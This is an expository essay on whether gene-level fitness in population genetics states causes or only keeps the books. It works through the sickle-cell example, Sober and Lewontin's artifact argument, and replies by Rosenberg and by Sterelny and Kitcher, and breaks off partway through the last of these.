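# Genic selection as bookkeeping or as a causal claim

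## How a gene is given a fitness, and what the number might mean

Natural selection changes a population when its members differ in ways that affect how many offspring they leave and offspring resemble their parents. Biologists since Darwin have mostly described the process in terms of organisms. Faster deer, for example, escape more predators, breed more, and pass on their speed. In population genetics, the mathematical study of how gene frequencies change, a biologist can instead assign a fitness to each version of a gene, then use those fitnesses and the present frequencies to calculate how common each version will be in the next generation.

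Philosophers and biologists agree on the arithmetic of gene fitness, but since the 1960s they have disagreed about whether the numbers represent causes of evolution or only record its results, with the causes lying in organisms or groups of organisms. *Genic selection* usually means selection for or against single genes, as opposed to whole organisms or groups, and the disagreement is about how much of evolution counts as genic selection. Similarly, one can ask whether naming the objective used to train an AI model (the quantity that training lowers or raises) states a cause of what the model does or only describes how someone scored it.

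### Genotypes and fitness

A gene has a particular place on a chromosome, its *locus*, and often comes in several versions, called *alleles*. Humans and most other animals inherit one set of chromosomes from each parent and so carry two alleles at each locus. The pair is the organism's *genotype* at that locus. If a population has two alleles, A and a, the possible genotypes are AA, Aa and aa. An organism with two copies of one allele is a *homozygote*, and one with two different alleles is a *heterozygote*. Ordinarily, half of a heterozygote's sperm or eggs carry one allele and half carry the other.

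*Fitness* measures expected success in reproduction. In the simplest models it is the chance that a fertilised egg of a given genotype survives to breed, with all survivors equally fertile. Only the ratios between fitnesses matter, so modellers usually set one genotype at 1 and express the others relative to it. Fitness is a tendency, and in a small population the actual results can differ greatly from it. In *Sex and Death*, the philosophers of biology Sterelny and Griffiths compare it to tossing a fair coin, which may well land heads three times in four but is very unlikely to land heads 750 times in a thousand. The models below assume a population large enough for the effects of chance to be negligible, and *random mating*, meaning that organisms pair without regard to their genotypes at the locus in question.

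### The argument of Williams and Dawkins

The biologist George Williams made the modern case for genic selection in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), and Richard Dawkins popularized it in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). Both were reacting against the then-common habit of explaining animal behavior by the good of the species. According to Ågren (2023), in *Genes and organisms in the legacy of the modern synthesis*, Williams told his wife that he would rather quit biology if such arguments counted as sound.

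Williams and Dawkins based part of their case on the fact that genes can outlast the genotypes they belong to. Williams's example was Socrates, whose genotype disappeared when he died because sexual reproduction breaks up each parent's combination of genes and passes half of it to each child. Copies of his genes may still exist. Williams and Dawkins used "gene" loosely here, to mean any stretch of chromosome that survives intact through enough generations for selection to act on it.

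Dawkins later introduced terms for this contrast. A *replicator* is an entity that leaves copies of itself, such as a stretch of DNA. A *vehicle* is a discrete body, usually an organism, that houses replicators and helps to preserve and spread them. Many philosophers prefer David Hull's term *interactor* to "vehicle". An interactor is anything that interacts with its environment as a single whole, so that some replicators spread more than others. It may be an organism, a group or even a gene.

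A critic can accept that genes outlive bodies and still hold that differences between bodies are the only cause of selection. *Units and Levels of Selection* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2005) argues that Dawkins was asking who ultimately benefits from selection. He never denied that predators and droughts act on bodies, and he called replicator survival and vehicle selection "two aspects of the same process".

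Williams's argument about averages does bear on causes. Whether an allele helps its carrier depends on the other alleles present, the climate, diseases and much else, so an obvious objection to genic selection is that no gene has a fitness of its own. Williams accepted this dependence but denied that it mattered. He argued that, however complex the interactions, substituting one allele for another must have some mean effect on fitness in a given population at a given time. One can calculate this mean effect at every locus in turn and regard adaptation as the outcome of selection at each locus separately.

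Dawkins explained the idea with an analogy to rowing. A coach picks a crew for the Oxford and Cambridge boat race, with several men competing for each seat. He cannot test them one at a time, because a boat needs a full crew, so every day he makes up three crews at random and races them against each other. A strong oarsman will sometimes lose because his crewmates are weak. After some weeks of reshuffling, that bad luck averages out, and the coach gives each seat to the man who has most often been in the winning boat. The seats stand for loci, the rivals for a seat stand for alleles, the boats stand for bodies, and the reshuffling stands for sexual reproduction.

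He also considered crews whose members affect one another. Suppose some candidates speak only English and others only German, and a crew with a common language rows faster. If most of the pool speaks English, a German speaker will usually be in a mixed boat and will usually lose. The coach, still judging men one by one, will end up with a crew of English speakers. If most of the pool had spoken German, the same men would have earned the opposite records. A man's record is good evidence of what he brings to any boat if the candidates differ only in strength, but when language matters, it depends as much on who else is in the pool. Much of the later dispute is about whether success is still credited to the right thing when records depend on the pool in this way.

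Williams also appealed to parsimony. He argued that biologists should explain an adaptation by the simplest sufficient form of selection, which he took to be selection between alternative alleles, and bring in selection among groups only when the simpler form cannot account for the evidence. This is a good argument against loose claims about the good of the species. A herd of deer can be fast because each deer runs well, without any selection between herds. The argument is much weaker as a reason to describe a single process by its alleles rather than its genotypes. Both descriptions give the same frequencies in every generation, so the one based on alleles does not assume fewer processes.

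### Calculating an allele's fitness

Let p be the frequency of allele A at the locus and q the frequency of allele a, so that p + q = 1. Under random mating, each fertilised egg in effect gets two alleles drawn at random from this pool, so the genotypes AA, Aa and aa occur in the proportions p², 2pq and q². Let their fitnesses be w1, w2 and w3 respectively.

Now count alleles in place of organisms. Among N eggs, the AA eggs hold 2Np² copies of A, two apiece, and the Aa eggs hold 2Npq copies, one apiece. Together that makes 2Np(p + q), or 2Np. So a fraction p of all the A alleles sit in AA eggs, where fitness is w1, and a fraction q sit in Aa eggs, where fitness is w2. Their average is

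W_A = w1p + w2q.

The same count for the other allele gives

W_a = w3q + w2p.

These are the *average allelic fitnesses*, which many textbooks call marginal fitnesses: the fitness of each allele averaged over the genotypes in which it occurs, with each genotype weighted by how often the allele occurs there. Averaging once more, over the two alleles, gives the mean fitness of the population:

W = pW_A + qW_a = p²w1 + 2pqw2 + q²w3.

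The frequency of A in the next generation is its present frequency multiplied by its fitness relative to that mean:

p′ = pW_A / W.

The change from one generation to the next is then

p′ − p = pq(W_A − W_a) / W.

The right-hand side is positive when W_A is larger than W_a, so A spreads when its average is the higher of the two and declines when it is the lower. If both alleles are present, change stops only when the averages are equal. Setting w1p + w2q equal to w3q + w2p and solving for q gives the equilibrium:

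q = (w2 − w1) / [(w2 − w1) + (w2 − w3)].

This value falls strictly between 0 and 1 only when the heterozygote is fitter than both homozygotes or less fit than both. If it is fitter, the population returns to the equilibrium after a disturbance. If it is less fit, any disturbance grows until one allele disappears.

The method also works when more than one gene matters. Evolution Textbook's *Derivation of Fisher's Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* applies it to any number of genes at once, in the simpler case of organisms that carry a single set of chromosomes. For each gene, it divides the population into carriers of one allele and carriers of the other. The mean fitness of the population is the average of the two groups' mean fitnesses, weighted by their frequencies. This is an identity, so it holds whatever makes the carriers live or die. That is why Williams could be so confident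 that an average would always be available, and also why one might suspect that the existence of the average reveals rather little about the causes of survival or death.

### The sickle-cell example

The standard example is the sickle allele, which affects haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. People with two copies develop sickle-cell anaemia and, without modern treatment, rarely survive infancy. People with one sickle and one normal allele make working haemoglobin and resist malaria better than people with two normal alleles. The heterozygote is therefore the fittest of the three genotypes where malaria is common.

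Suppose people with two normal alleles have a fitness of 0.9, those with one normal and one sickle allele have 1.0, and those with two sickle alleles have 0.2. If the sickle allele is rare, with a frequency of 0.01, ninety-nine in every hundred sickle alleles are paired with a normal one. The sickle allele's average fitness is then 0.2 × 0.01 + 1.0 × 0.99 = 0.992, and the normal allele's is 0.9 × 0.99 + 1.0 × 0.01 = 0.901. The sickle allele spreads because its average fitness is higher, even though inheriting two copies can kill an infant.

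As the sickle allele spreads, more of its copies are paired with another sickle copy, and its average fitness drops. The formula gives an equilibrium frequency of 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8), or one ninth, where both alleles have an average fitness of 0.911. Above that frequency, the sickle allele has a lower average fitness than the other allele and declines, as the last row below shows.

| Sickle frequency | Sickle allele's fitness | Normal allele's fitness | Sickle frequency one generation later |
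|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.992 | 0.901 | 0.011 |
| 0.111 (one ninth) | 0.911 | 0.911 | 0.111 |
| 0.250 | 0.800 | 0.925 | 0.224 |

At the equilibrium, one newborn in 81 has two sickle alleles and about one in five has a single copy. The two alleles now have the same average fitness, but selection on the three genotypes is as harsh as before. Malaria, haemoglobin and the genotype fitnesses are the same in every row of the table. The sickle allele's fitness falls from 0.992 to 0.800 only because it is paired with another sickle allele more often.

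### Record or cause

A person who reads 0.992 off this table may be making either of two claims. A *bookkeeping claim* is that the number correctly records or predicts the change in frequency. An error in the genotype counts, the survival rates or the mating pattern could refute it, but it leaves open what produced the change. A *causal claim* is that the number refers to something that produces the change, so that altering that thing would alter the outcome. This claim must also be correct about populations in which someone has intervened.

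Eradicating malaria is an intervention of the right kind. Suppose that it raises the fitness of people with two normal alleles from 0.9 to 1.0 and affects nobody else. In a population at the old equilibrium, the normal allele's average fitness rises from 0.911 to 1.0, while the sickle allele's stays at 0.911. The sickle allele's frequency then begins to fall, from 0.111 to about 0.102 in one generation. The claim that malaria was keeping the sickle allele common passes this test, and a doctor could make and check that claim without computing an allele's fitness. The point at issue is whether the allele's average fitness is also a cause or only a record of malaria's effect.

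In the 1980s the philosopher Elliott Sober distinguished *selection for* a trait from *selection of* a trait, and most later writers have used the distinction. *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober 2008) restates it. There is selection for a trait when having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better. There is selection of a trait when the individuals that have it are fitter on average than those that lack it, whether or not the trait causes the difference.

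Sober's example is a toy that sorts marbles through a filter with round holes. All the round marbles are red, and none of the square ones are. Only red marbles pass through, so there is selection of red marbles, but the selection is for roundness, because a marble's shape determines whether it fits through the holes. A round green marble would also pass. Since colour and shape always go together in this batch, counting the marbles that pass can't show which property matters. That requires examining the filter or testing a marble with a different combination of colour and shape.

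Genes can become more common in the same way, without affecting survival themselves. Sterelny and Griffiths describe a favourable mutation in one gene of a mitochondrion, a structure in the cell that has its own small genome. Cells copy and transmit that genome whole, so its other genes spread along with the mutated one. Each of them now has a higher average fitness than its rivals, but only the mutation made a difference to survival. Williams and Dawkins would have divided the case differently because, as Ågren observes, their definition counts a whole mitochondrial genome as one gene. But neighbouring alleles on an ordinary chromosome can also be inherited together until recombination separates them.

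Average allelic fitness measures selection of an allele. If W_A is greater than W_a, there is by definition selection of A. Selection for A is a further claim that needs its own evidence, which is often available. Biologists, for example, have good grounds for saying there was selection for DDT resistance in farm pests and for dark colouring in moths. Sober considers any argument self-refuting if it would rule out all such statements.

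A claim that falls short of "selection for" can still be more than description. Sober divides the theory of natural selection into source laws, which describe the circumstances that make one trait fitter than another, and consequence laws, which describe what happens to a population given those fitnesses. The rule p′ = pW_A / W is a consequence law. Sober holds that consequence laws about "selection of" a trait already give causal explanations of a kind, and that source laws fill in the detail. The argument is therefore mainly about whether the allele's or the genotype's fitness belongs in a causal explanation, and less about whether any fitness does.

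An allele's average fitness can also be read as describing an intervention. The views of Williams and Dawkins descend from the population genetics of the statistician R. A. Fisher, who defined two averages for an allele. The *average excess* compares carriers of one allele with carriers of the other as they occur in the population. The *average effect*, on a causal reading of Fisher, is the mean change in fitness from physically swapping one allele for the other and leaving the rest unchanged. In the sickle-cell model the two agree. If a sickle allele replaces a randomly chosen normal allele in the population with q = 0.01, its partner is normal in 99 cases out of 100, and fitness rises by 0.1. In the remaining case the partner is a sickle allele, and fitness falls by 0.8. The mean change is 0.099 − 0.008, or 0.091, which equals the difference between the two alleles' average fitnesses, 0.992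 and 0.901.

So the difference between the averages correctly gives the average effect of swapping alleles, at least while the population stays as it is, and is therefore more than a tally of survivors. But no egg gains 0.091 from the swap. Each one gains 0.1 or loses 0.8, and the average combines these gains and losses in proportions that depend on the population's makeup. Sober and the geneticist Richard Lewontin argue that such an average is an artifact, not a cause. Kim Sterelny and Philip Kitcher reply that the partner allele is part of the environment in which a gene does well or badly.

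### The word "bookkeeping"

Philosophers usually trace the accounting metaphor to William Wimsatt's *Reductionistic research strategies and their biases in the units of selection controversy* (1980), which criticizes gene-level models as bookkeeping for a process whose causes may lie among larger units. Wimsatt, a philosopher of science, studied the habits of thought that lead researchers to explain wholes by their parts, and listed the errors these habits encourage. An online reader's summary, *Reductionist research strategies and their biases*, lists first "descriptive localization", which is describing a relation as though it were a property of one thing. Calling 0.992 "the fitness of the sickle allele" invites this mistake because it makes the number sound like a feature of a molecule, when it depends on the allele, its likely partners, their frequencies and the local mosquitoes.

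The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould bluntly wrote in 1992 that the whole appeal of gene selectionism rests on "the confusion of bookkeeping with causality". He was writing in The New York Review of Books, in a hostile review of Helena Cronin's *The Ant and the Peacock*, which praises the gene's point of view. Selection at any level changes gene frequencies, and Gould thought some biologists had mistaken this record of selection's effects for their cause.

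Gould's example was a lineage of cats with two groups of five species each. Suppose the groups compete only as species, and after ten million years one group has died out and the other has grown to fifteen species. The two groups had different genes, so gene frequencies across the lineage have changed a great deal, although by hypothesis nothing happened at the level of genes. Changes at higher levels always affect the genes in this way, but changes in the genes need not affect higher levels. For example, a gene may multiply its copies within a genome while the organism carries on as before. This asymmetry makes the gene a convenient unit for recording change of every kind.

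The cat example shows that a change in gene frequencies is not, by itself, evidence that genes were the units under selection. So even if every case of selection has a gene-level description, it does not follow that every case is selection acting on genes. But the example stipulates where the causes are, so it cannot show where they are in nature, and it gives no reason to think that genes are never units of selection. Gould held that selection works on genes, organisms, local populations and species at once. For the stronger conclusion that genes cannot be the only units, he relied on the separate premise that most traits of organisms come from interactions among genes and are not simple sums of what each gene contributes.

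The bookkeeping metaphor has also been used to support gene selection, in what Sterelny and Griffiths call the "bookkeeping argument". They reason that if the fate of genes records all of evolution, then genes provide common terms for comparing processes that otherwise look quite unlike. For example, some stretches of DNA have no effect on the organism that carries them, so if selection preserves them, it must do so through their own chemistry. If communities of magpies competed with one another and the aggressive communities won, selection would be working through a trait of the community. Both cases can be described as replicators spreading because of their effects, wherever those effects occur. Sterelny and Griffiths report that Sober accepts that all evolutionary change can be represented as change in gene frequencies, but objects that this representation loses information about why the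 frequencies change.

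## Sober and Lewontin's argument that gene-level fitness is an artifact

Sober and Lewontin (1982) gave the fullest early statement of that objection in *Artifact, Cause and Genic Selection*. They criticized a version of the parsimony argument that they found in Williams and Dawkins. Biologists can represent any case of evolution by natural selection by giving each allele a *selection coefficient*, a number for how far its fitness departs from a chosen standard. According to the parsimony argument, it is therefore simplest to regard all selection as selection for or against single genes.

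Sober and Lewontin accepted that selection can be represented at the level of genes, and they did not claim that the gene-level formula gives the wrong frequencies in any population. They denied that we can infer from the formula's success what selection acts on. They called an allele's average fitness an *artifact* because it results from averaging over genotypes and need not correspond to anything that plays a causal role.

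Sober and Lewontin conceded that the gene-level and genotype-level models always agree about allele frequencies, so no record of allele frequencies can be evidence for one over the other. They therefore had to show that the gene-level numbers mislead people who treat them as statements about causes.

### When both homozygotes die

Their main example is an extreme form of heterozygote superiority. All AA and aa organisms die before they can breed and all Aa organisms survive, so the fitnesses of AA, Aa and aa are 0, 1 and 0. Suppose the two alleles are equally common. Random mating then produces fertilised eggs in the proportions 1/4 AA, 1/2 Aa and 1/4 aa. Both homozygotes die, so all the adults are Aa. Half of their sperm and eggs carry A and half carry a, so the next generation starts at 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 again. This cycle repeats for as long as these conditions last. Half of every generation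 dies before breeding, and the frequency of A stays at one half throughout.

Alleles A and a each have an average fitness of 0 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/2 = 1/2, which is also the mean fitness of the population. Geneticists usually divide by that mean, which gives both alleles a relative fitness of 1 and a selection coefficient of 0. A biologist who measured selection by these coefficients would conclude that there was none, even though selection kills half of the fertilised eggs.

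Before the division by the mean, each allele has a fitness of 1/2, which correctly implies that half its copies are lost. A defender of the gene-level model might therefore object that the division hides the deaths. But each allele would also have a fitness of 1/2 if a flood killed half of all the eggs regardless of genotype, and that would not be selection at this locus. To tell the two cases apart at equilibrium, a biologist has to find out which genotypes die.

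The two cases also differ if something disturbs the frequencies. Suppose A rises to 0.6. With lethal homozygotes, the average fitness of A is then 0.4, that of a is 0.6, and the population mean is 0.48. The formula gives 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.48 = 0.5, so the population returns to equilibrium in a single generation, because all the survivors are heterozygotes. After a flood, A would stay at 0.6. The gene-level model predicts both outcomes correctly. The example therefore refutes the rule "no difference in allelic fitness, no selection", but a defender of genic selection can drop that rule and keep the model.

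### Allele frequencies as causes and as weights

Sober and Lewontin also objected to how allelic fitnesses behave away from equilibrium. In the lethal example, the relative fitness of A is 5 when A makes up a tenth of the alleles, 1 when it makes up half, and about 0.56 when it makes up nine tenths. The allele's fitness changes even though the biology of each genotype stays fixed, with every AA organism dying and every Aa organism living. They call allelic coefficients "gerrymandered hodgepodges" of genotype coefficients and gene frequencies, in a passage quoted in *Heritability and The Units of Selection*, López Beltrán's 1987 Cambridge dissertation defending genic selection.

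Sober and Lewontin did not object to frequency dependence as such. Some edible butterflies look like a species that tastes bad, and birds that have tried that species avoid both. The warning pattern protects mimics well when they are rare, because almost every butterfly with the pattern tastes bad. When mimics are common, birds often find that butterflies with the pattern taste good, and they attack them more. The frequency of mimics is a cause of what happens to each one, because surrounding a single mimic with more mimics lowers its chance of survival without changing its genes.

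The same experiment has no effect on a lethal homozygote, which dies whether A is rare or common, or on a heterozygote, which lives in either case. Frequency affects the allele's fitness only as a weight in the average. A defender of genic selection can reply that the weight also reflects a physical fact about the population. If A is common, a new sperm carrying A is more likely to meet an egg carrying A, and López Beltrán quotes the historian of biology Jonathan Hodge's view that frequencies matter to selection only through such physical consequences. The contrast with mimicry therefore holds for organisms. It is less clear for a copy of an allele, because its partner allele is outside it, and Sterelny and Kitcher later based their reply on this point.

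A further argument concerns what can be derived from what. Genotype fitnesses and allele frequencies together fix the allelic fitnesses. In general the derivation does not run the other way, which Sober and Lewontin took as evidence that the genotype numbers are the basic ones. A footnote in their paper allows an exception where there are only two alleles. Scale the fitnesses so that the heterozygote has 1, and the equations from the previous section have just two unknowns left:

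w1 = (W_A − q) / p and w3 = (W_a − p) / q.

The sickle-cell figures can serve as a check. When the sickle allele's frequency was 0.01, its average fitness was 0.992. Subtracting 0.99 and dividing by 0.01 gives 0.2, the correct fitness for people with two sickle alleles.

With three alleles the method fails. There are six genotypes, so even after setting the fitness of one to 1, there are five unknown genotype fitnesses and only three allelic fitnesses from which to calculate them. Suppose alleles A, B and C each have a frequency of one third. In one population all six genotypes have a fitness of 1. In another, AA and BC have a fitness of 0.7, BB and AC have 1.3, and AB and CC have 1. Every allele has an average fitness of 1 in both populations, although there is no selection in the first and a good deal in the second.

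The trouble with these three numbers is missing information, which is roughly how *Is there an Empirical Disagreement between Genic and Genotypic Selection Models?* (2014) summarizes the early critics' charge. But the information is lost because the averages are recorded at a single set of frequencies. Someone who knew how A's average fitness varied with the frequencies of all three alleles could work out the fitness of every genotype involving A. When nearly all the partners are B, for example, the average is nearly the fitness of AB. The asymmetry therefore holds between genotype fitnesses and allelic fitnesses at one set of frequencies, but not between genotype fitnesses and the full rule by which allelic fitnesses change. Even a derivation that ran in only one direction would not settle what causes what. One can derive the height of a flagpole from the length of its shadow and the angle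 of the sun, but the shadow does not cause the pole to be that height.

### Two chromosomes in a grasshopper

If averaging over partner alleles produces artifacts, so should averaging over anything else in the genome that affects the outcome. Sober and Lewontin made this point with data that Lewontin and the geneticist Michael White had collected on an Australian grasshopper, *Moraba scura* (now *Keyacris scurra*). Two of its chromosomes, labelled CD and EF, come in more than one form because a stretch of the chromosome has been rearranged. Grasshoppers inherit each form as a block, so for this purpose the forms behave like alleles. Chromosome CD has a standard form, ST, and a form called BL. Chromosome EF has its own standard form, also written ST, and a form called TD. Nine combinations are possible, with these estimated fitnesses:

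| Chromosome EF | CD is ST/ST | CD is ST/BL | CD is BL/BL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST/ST | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.834 |
| ST/TD | 0.670 | 1.006 | 0.901 |
| TD/TD | 0.657 | 0.657 | 1.067 |

In the left-hand column, a grasshopper does worse the more copies of TD it has. In the right-hand column, it does better the more copies it has. In the middle column, one copy makes almost no difference and two copies are very harmful. No single statement about whether TD is good or bad for a grasshopper is true of all three columns.

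A geneticist who studied only chromosome EF would still find a fitness for each of its three genotypes, by averaging across the rows. If BL has a frequency of one half and the two chromosomes combine at random, the average fitness of TD/TD is 0.760 and that of ST/ST is 0.906. If the frequency of BL rises to nine tenths, the order reverses, with TD/TD at 0.989 and ST/ST at 0.863, even though the nine numbers in the table stay the same.

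This example illustrates Sober and Lewontin's point that the fitnesses of single-locus genotypes (pairs of alleles at one place), like those of genes, can be artifacts of the fitnesses of larger combinations. Lewontin had argued in his 1974 book *The Genetic Basis of Evolutionary Change* that geneticists can treat two loci separately only if their effects on fitness multiply, so that the ratio between the fitnesses of two genotypes at one locus is the same whatever is at the other. In the grasshopper, the ratio of TD/TD's fitness to ST/ST's is 0.83 in the left-hand column and 1.28 in the right-hand one.

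Biologists have since questioned these data. *An endangered flightless grasshopper with strong genetic structure maintains population genetic variation* describes how some critics attributed the pattern partly to weak inbreeding and others to the advantage shifting between forms over time. Sober and Lewontin's argument does not depend on the exact values, since it needs only that some combinations interact in this way. The doubts matter more for estimating how often selection in nature works on large combinations of genes, though data from one grasshopper species could not settle that question even if they were sound.

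More seriously, if chromosome EF's fitnesses are artifacts because they average over chromosome CD, the nine fitnesses in the table may be artifacts too, because they average over all the other chromosomes and over dry and wet years. If every average were ruled out, selection could act only on individual organisms in particular circumstances. Sober and Lewontin needed a rule for deciding which averages are harmless.

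### The lethal gene and its suppressor

Sober and Lewontin considered a case in which the gene-level description seems right even though context matters. Suppose a gene kills any organism that carries it unless a particular gene at another locus suppresses the effect. If no carrier has the suppressor, the lethal gene's average fitness is 0, and if nine in ten have it, the average is 0.9. It is natural to say that there is selection against the lethal gene, and Sober and Lewontin agreed, although their earlier reasoning would suggest selection on pairs of genes because a carrier's fitness depends on the combination. Dependence on context is therefore not enough to show that selection acts on something larger than the gene.

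The lethal gene harms some organisms, has no effect on others, and never helps, whereas the sickle allele helps or harms depending on the allele it is paired with. This contrast motivates the *uniform-effect requirement* that a property is selected for only if its effect on fitness has the same direction in every relevant context. Sober later made this exact: a gene is selected for only if having it raises fitness in at least one context and lowers it in none, and the reverse holds for selection against a gene. López Beltrán calls this the "Pareto-style requirement", after the economists' idea of a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off.

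Genic selection can meet the requirement. Sober and Lewontin accepted meiotic drive, in which an allele gets into more than its share of sperm or eggs, as a genuine case. Ordinary directional selection can also qualify. If AA, Aa and aa have fitnesses of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, replacing an a with an A adds 0.1 whichever allele it is paired with. But the average fitness of A is 0.91 when A has a frequency of 0.1, and 0.99 when it has a frequency of 0.9. An allele's fitness can therefore change while the genotype fitnesses stay fixed, even where Sober and Lewontin's own test allows selection for the allele. That weakens their earlier objection that allelic fitnesses shift. The shift in the lethal example indicates a problem only because the allele raises fitness when paired with one allele and lowers it when paired with the other.

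In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), Sober argues that a factor with opposite effects on different individuals can be a cause in each of them without being a cause in the population. Suppose smoking raised the risk of a heart attack in some people and lowered it in others. It could still have caused one particular person's heart attack, but it would have no single effect in the population as a whole, and an average over the two kinds of people would describe neither. Similarly, a second copy of the sickle allele can cause one infant's death and a single copy can save another from malaria, but the allele has no overall causal role.

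López Beltrán replied that this counts every context equally, however rarely it occurs. When the A allele is scarce in the lethal example, almost all its copies are in heterozygotes and it spreads fast. He thought it "ludicrous" to deny that A is a positive causal factor in its spread merely because its favourable contexts later become scarcer. He proposed weighting each context by its probability, which average allelic fitness already does. He also warned that no causal factor in evolution may satisfy the requirement if it is applied strictly. Sterelny and Kitcher made a similar objection, using the example of moths whose colouring helps them in some woods and harms them in others.

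These objections show that the requirement does not settle which contexts are "relevant". If a single rare exception is enough to disqualify a trait, hardly any trait is selected for, including traits of whole organisms. If sufficiently rare exceptions can be ignored, there is a good case that the sickle allele is selected for at a frequency of 0.01, since 99 in 100 of its copies are in the favourable context. Sober and Lewontin's verdict on the sickle allele is most persuasive near the equilibrium, where the harm and the benefit are equal when each is weighted by its frequency.

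Sober himself may also not have kept to one standard. With the biologist David Sloan Wilson, he later argued against averaging the fitnesses of individuals across groups, because the average can hide selection between groups. Okasha (2004), in *The “averaging fallacy” and the levels of selection*, finds the two arguments incompatible if taken at face value, because anyone who accepts the 1982 criterion for when averaging is illegitimate has to reject the later one, and vice versa. He suggests that the two might be reconciled because "genic selection" is ambiguous.

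### Grue and net force

Sober and Lewontin connected their criticism to the general danger in science of *reification*, which is treating an abstraction as though it were a thing with powers of its own. They illustrated this danger with two analogies from philosophy.

One analogy uses "grue", a colour word invented by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. In a common version, a thing is grue if it is green before some chosen date or blue from that date on. An emerald that always stays green therefore stops being grue on that date. It has lost a property, but nothing has happened to it. Likewise, the fitness of A falls from 5 to 0.56 as A becomes common, even though AA organisms still die and Aa organisms still live.

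The comparison with grue is a fair warning that a change can result merely from how a property is defined, but it is weaker as proof that allelic fitness is like grue. Goodman pointed out that someone brought up with "grue" and its partner "bleen" (blue before the date, green after) could define "green" using those two words and a date, so a complicated definition does not by itself show which property is artificial. Allelic fitness also has a better claim to be real than grue does. An emerald behaves the same after the date passes, but when A becomes common, a larger share of its copies end up in organisms that die. Its average fitness falls because of this real change in what happens to the copies, even though each genotype has the same effects as before.

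The other analogy is with the forces on a lamp hanging from a chain. The lamp is at rest because its weight pulls it down and the chain pulls it up equally hard. The net force is zero, but both forces still act on the lamp, and their strength cannot be worked out from the net force alone. Similarly, an allele's selection coefficient is zero at equilibrium because the deaths of AA organisms remove copies of A, the deaths of aa organisms remove copies of a, and the effects on allele frequency cancel.

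The comparison with net force fits the equilibrium better than grue does, but it proves less than Sober and Lewontin wanted. Physicists calculate net force from its components, but they do not regard it as an artifact. It determines the lamp's acceleration. Some philosophers, including Nancy Cartwright in a 1980 article that Sober and Lewontin cite, have even argued that the components are the fiction. A defender of genic selection could happily accept that average allelic fitness stands to genotype fitnesses as net force stands to its components.

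The defender would be wrong to press the point very far, though, because the two pulls act on one lamp, whereas an allele's average fitness combines things that happen to different organisms. No single organism is killed both as AA and as aa. In that respect, an allele's average fitness is closer to a country's average income than to a net force. Average income can rise without any change in anyone's earnings if some poor people move away.

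### Rosenberg's objection

The philosopher Alex Rosenberg replied in the same journal with *Coefficients, effects, and genic selection* (1983). According to the passages that López Beltrán quotes, he accused Sober and Lewontin of confusing genic selection, which is a theory about causes, with a convenient mathematical model of it, and argued that faults in the model don't count against the theory. He added that selection coefficients, both genic and genotypic, are effects of fitness differences and cause nothing.

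In *Reply to Rosenberg on Genic Selectionism*, Sober and Lewontin (1983) answered that Rosenberg had "matters precisely backwards", since confusing a model with a causal theory was the mistake they had found in Williams and Dawkins. They restated their main point that being able to represent evolution by coefficients attached to single genes does not imply that selection is always for or against having those genes.

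That reply is enough to defend the restated conclusion, which is purely negative. It gives less support to the 1982 paper's stronger suggestion that the causes lie at the level of genotypes. If no coefficient is a cause, the constancy of the numbers 0, 1 and 0 cannot show that genotypes are causes, because those numbers too are a record of how many organisms of each kind survive. The evidence that the pair of alleles matters has to come from physiology, as it does in sickle-cell anaemia.

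Rosenberg also questioned the example of the lethal homozygotes. Since the gene and genotype ratios are the same from one generation to the next, he thought it "equally reasonable to deny that any selection is taking place". The genotype proportions change within each generation as the homozygotes die, but he held that this is arguably not selection.

His denial is hard to accept. Suppose a treatment saved all the AA organisms and did nothing for the others. A would rise from one half to two thirds in one generation, so the deaths of AA organisms had helped keep it at one half. Curing a genotype's fatal condition could not have that effect in a population where no selection was going on.

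López Beltrán, though sympathetic to Rosenberg, preferred to say that there is selection in this case but no evolution. Quantitative genetics, the study of how measurable traits respond to selection, supports his view. Geneticists divide the variation in fitness among organisms into an *additive* part, which alleles contribute individually and which produces a response to selection, and a remainder that comes from particular combinations of alleles. In the lethal example at equilibrium, the variance in fitness is 0.25 and the additive part is zero. If the frequency of A were 0.6, the additive part would be about 8 per cent of the variance, enough to drive the population back to equilibrium. In a more recent paper, the biologist Sonya Clegg and a co-author discuss how, when heterozygotes have the advantage, being heterozygous can be heritable and under selection while allele frequencies stay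 the same.

López Beltrán concluded from this that selection among bodies and selection among replicators are two processes, linked only when differences between alleles are reliably associated with differences in survival. At the equilibrium the association vanishes, so there is selection among bodies but none among replicators. On this view, the gene-level coefficient of zero is correct because it measures selection among replicators, and Sober and Lewontin were wrong to expect it to measure selection among bodies.

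## Sterelny and Kitcher on treating other genes as part of the environment

López Beltrán defended the gene-level coefficient of zero by limiting what it measures. Kim Sterelny and Philip Kitcher defended genic selection differently in *The Return of the Gene* (1988). They let an allele have a separate fitness in each kind of environment where its copies occur, rather than a single fitness across the whole population, and they counted the other allele at the locus as part of that environment.

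Biologists already accept that selection can act on a trait whose effect depends on the environment, such as a thick coat, which helps a mammal in Norway and harms it in Kenya. An allele's environment includes its partner allele, the rest of the genome, the cell and the body, as well as the climate and predators outside. Williams had discussed a gene's "genetic environment" in 1966, and Sterelny and Kitcher developed the idea into a reply to Sober and Lewontin.

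### An allele's fitness beside a given partner

The *contextual allelic fitness* of an allele is its fitness in one stated genotype, with the partner allele counted as part of its environment. In the sickle-cell model, people with one normal and one sickle allele (heterozygotes) have a fitness of 1.0. Sterelny and Kitcher interpret such a number as the expected copying success of a normal allele paired with a sickle allele. It is equally the expected copying success of a sickle allele paired with a normal one. Both readings work because a heterozygote ordinarily puts each allele into half of its sperm or eggs, so anything that raises the person's reproduction by a tenth raises the expected copies of each allele by a tenth.

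One can now sort every allele copy in the population by its partner:

| Partner allele | Normal allele's fitness | Sickle allele's fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Sickle | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Normal | 0.9 | 1.0 |

A normal allele paired with a sickle allele does much better than a second sickle allele would, because it prevents anaemia. A sickle allele paired with a normal allele does slightly better than a second normal allele would, because it protects against malaria. Allele frequencies don't affect which allele does better in each environment.

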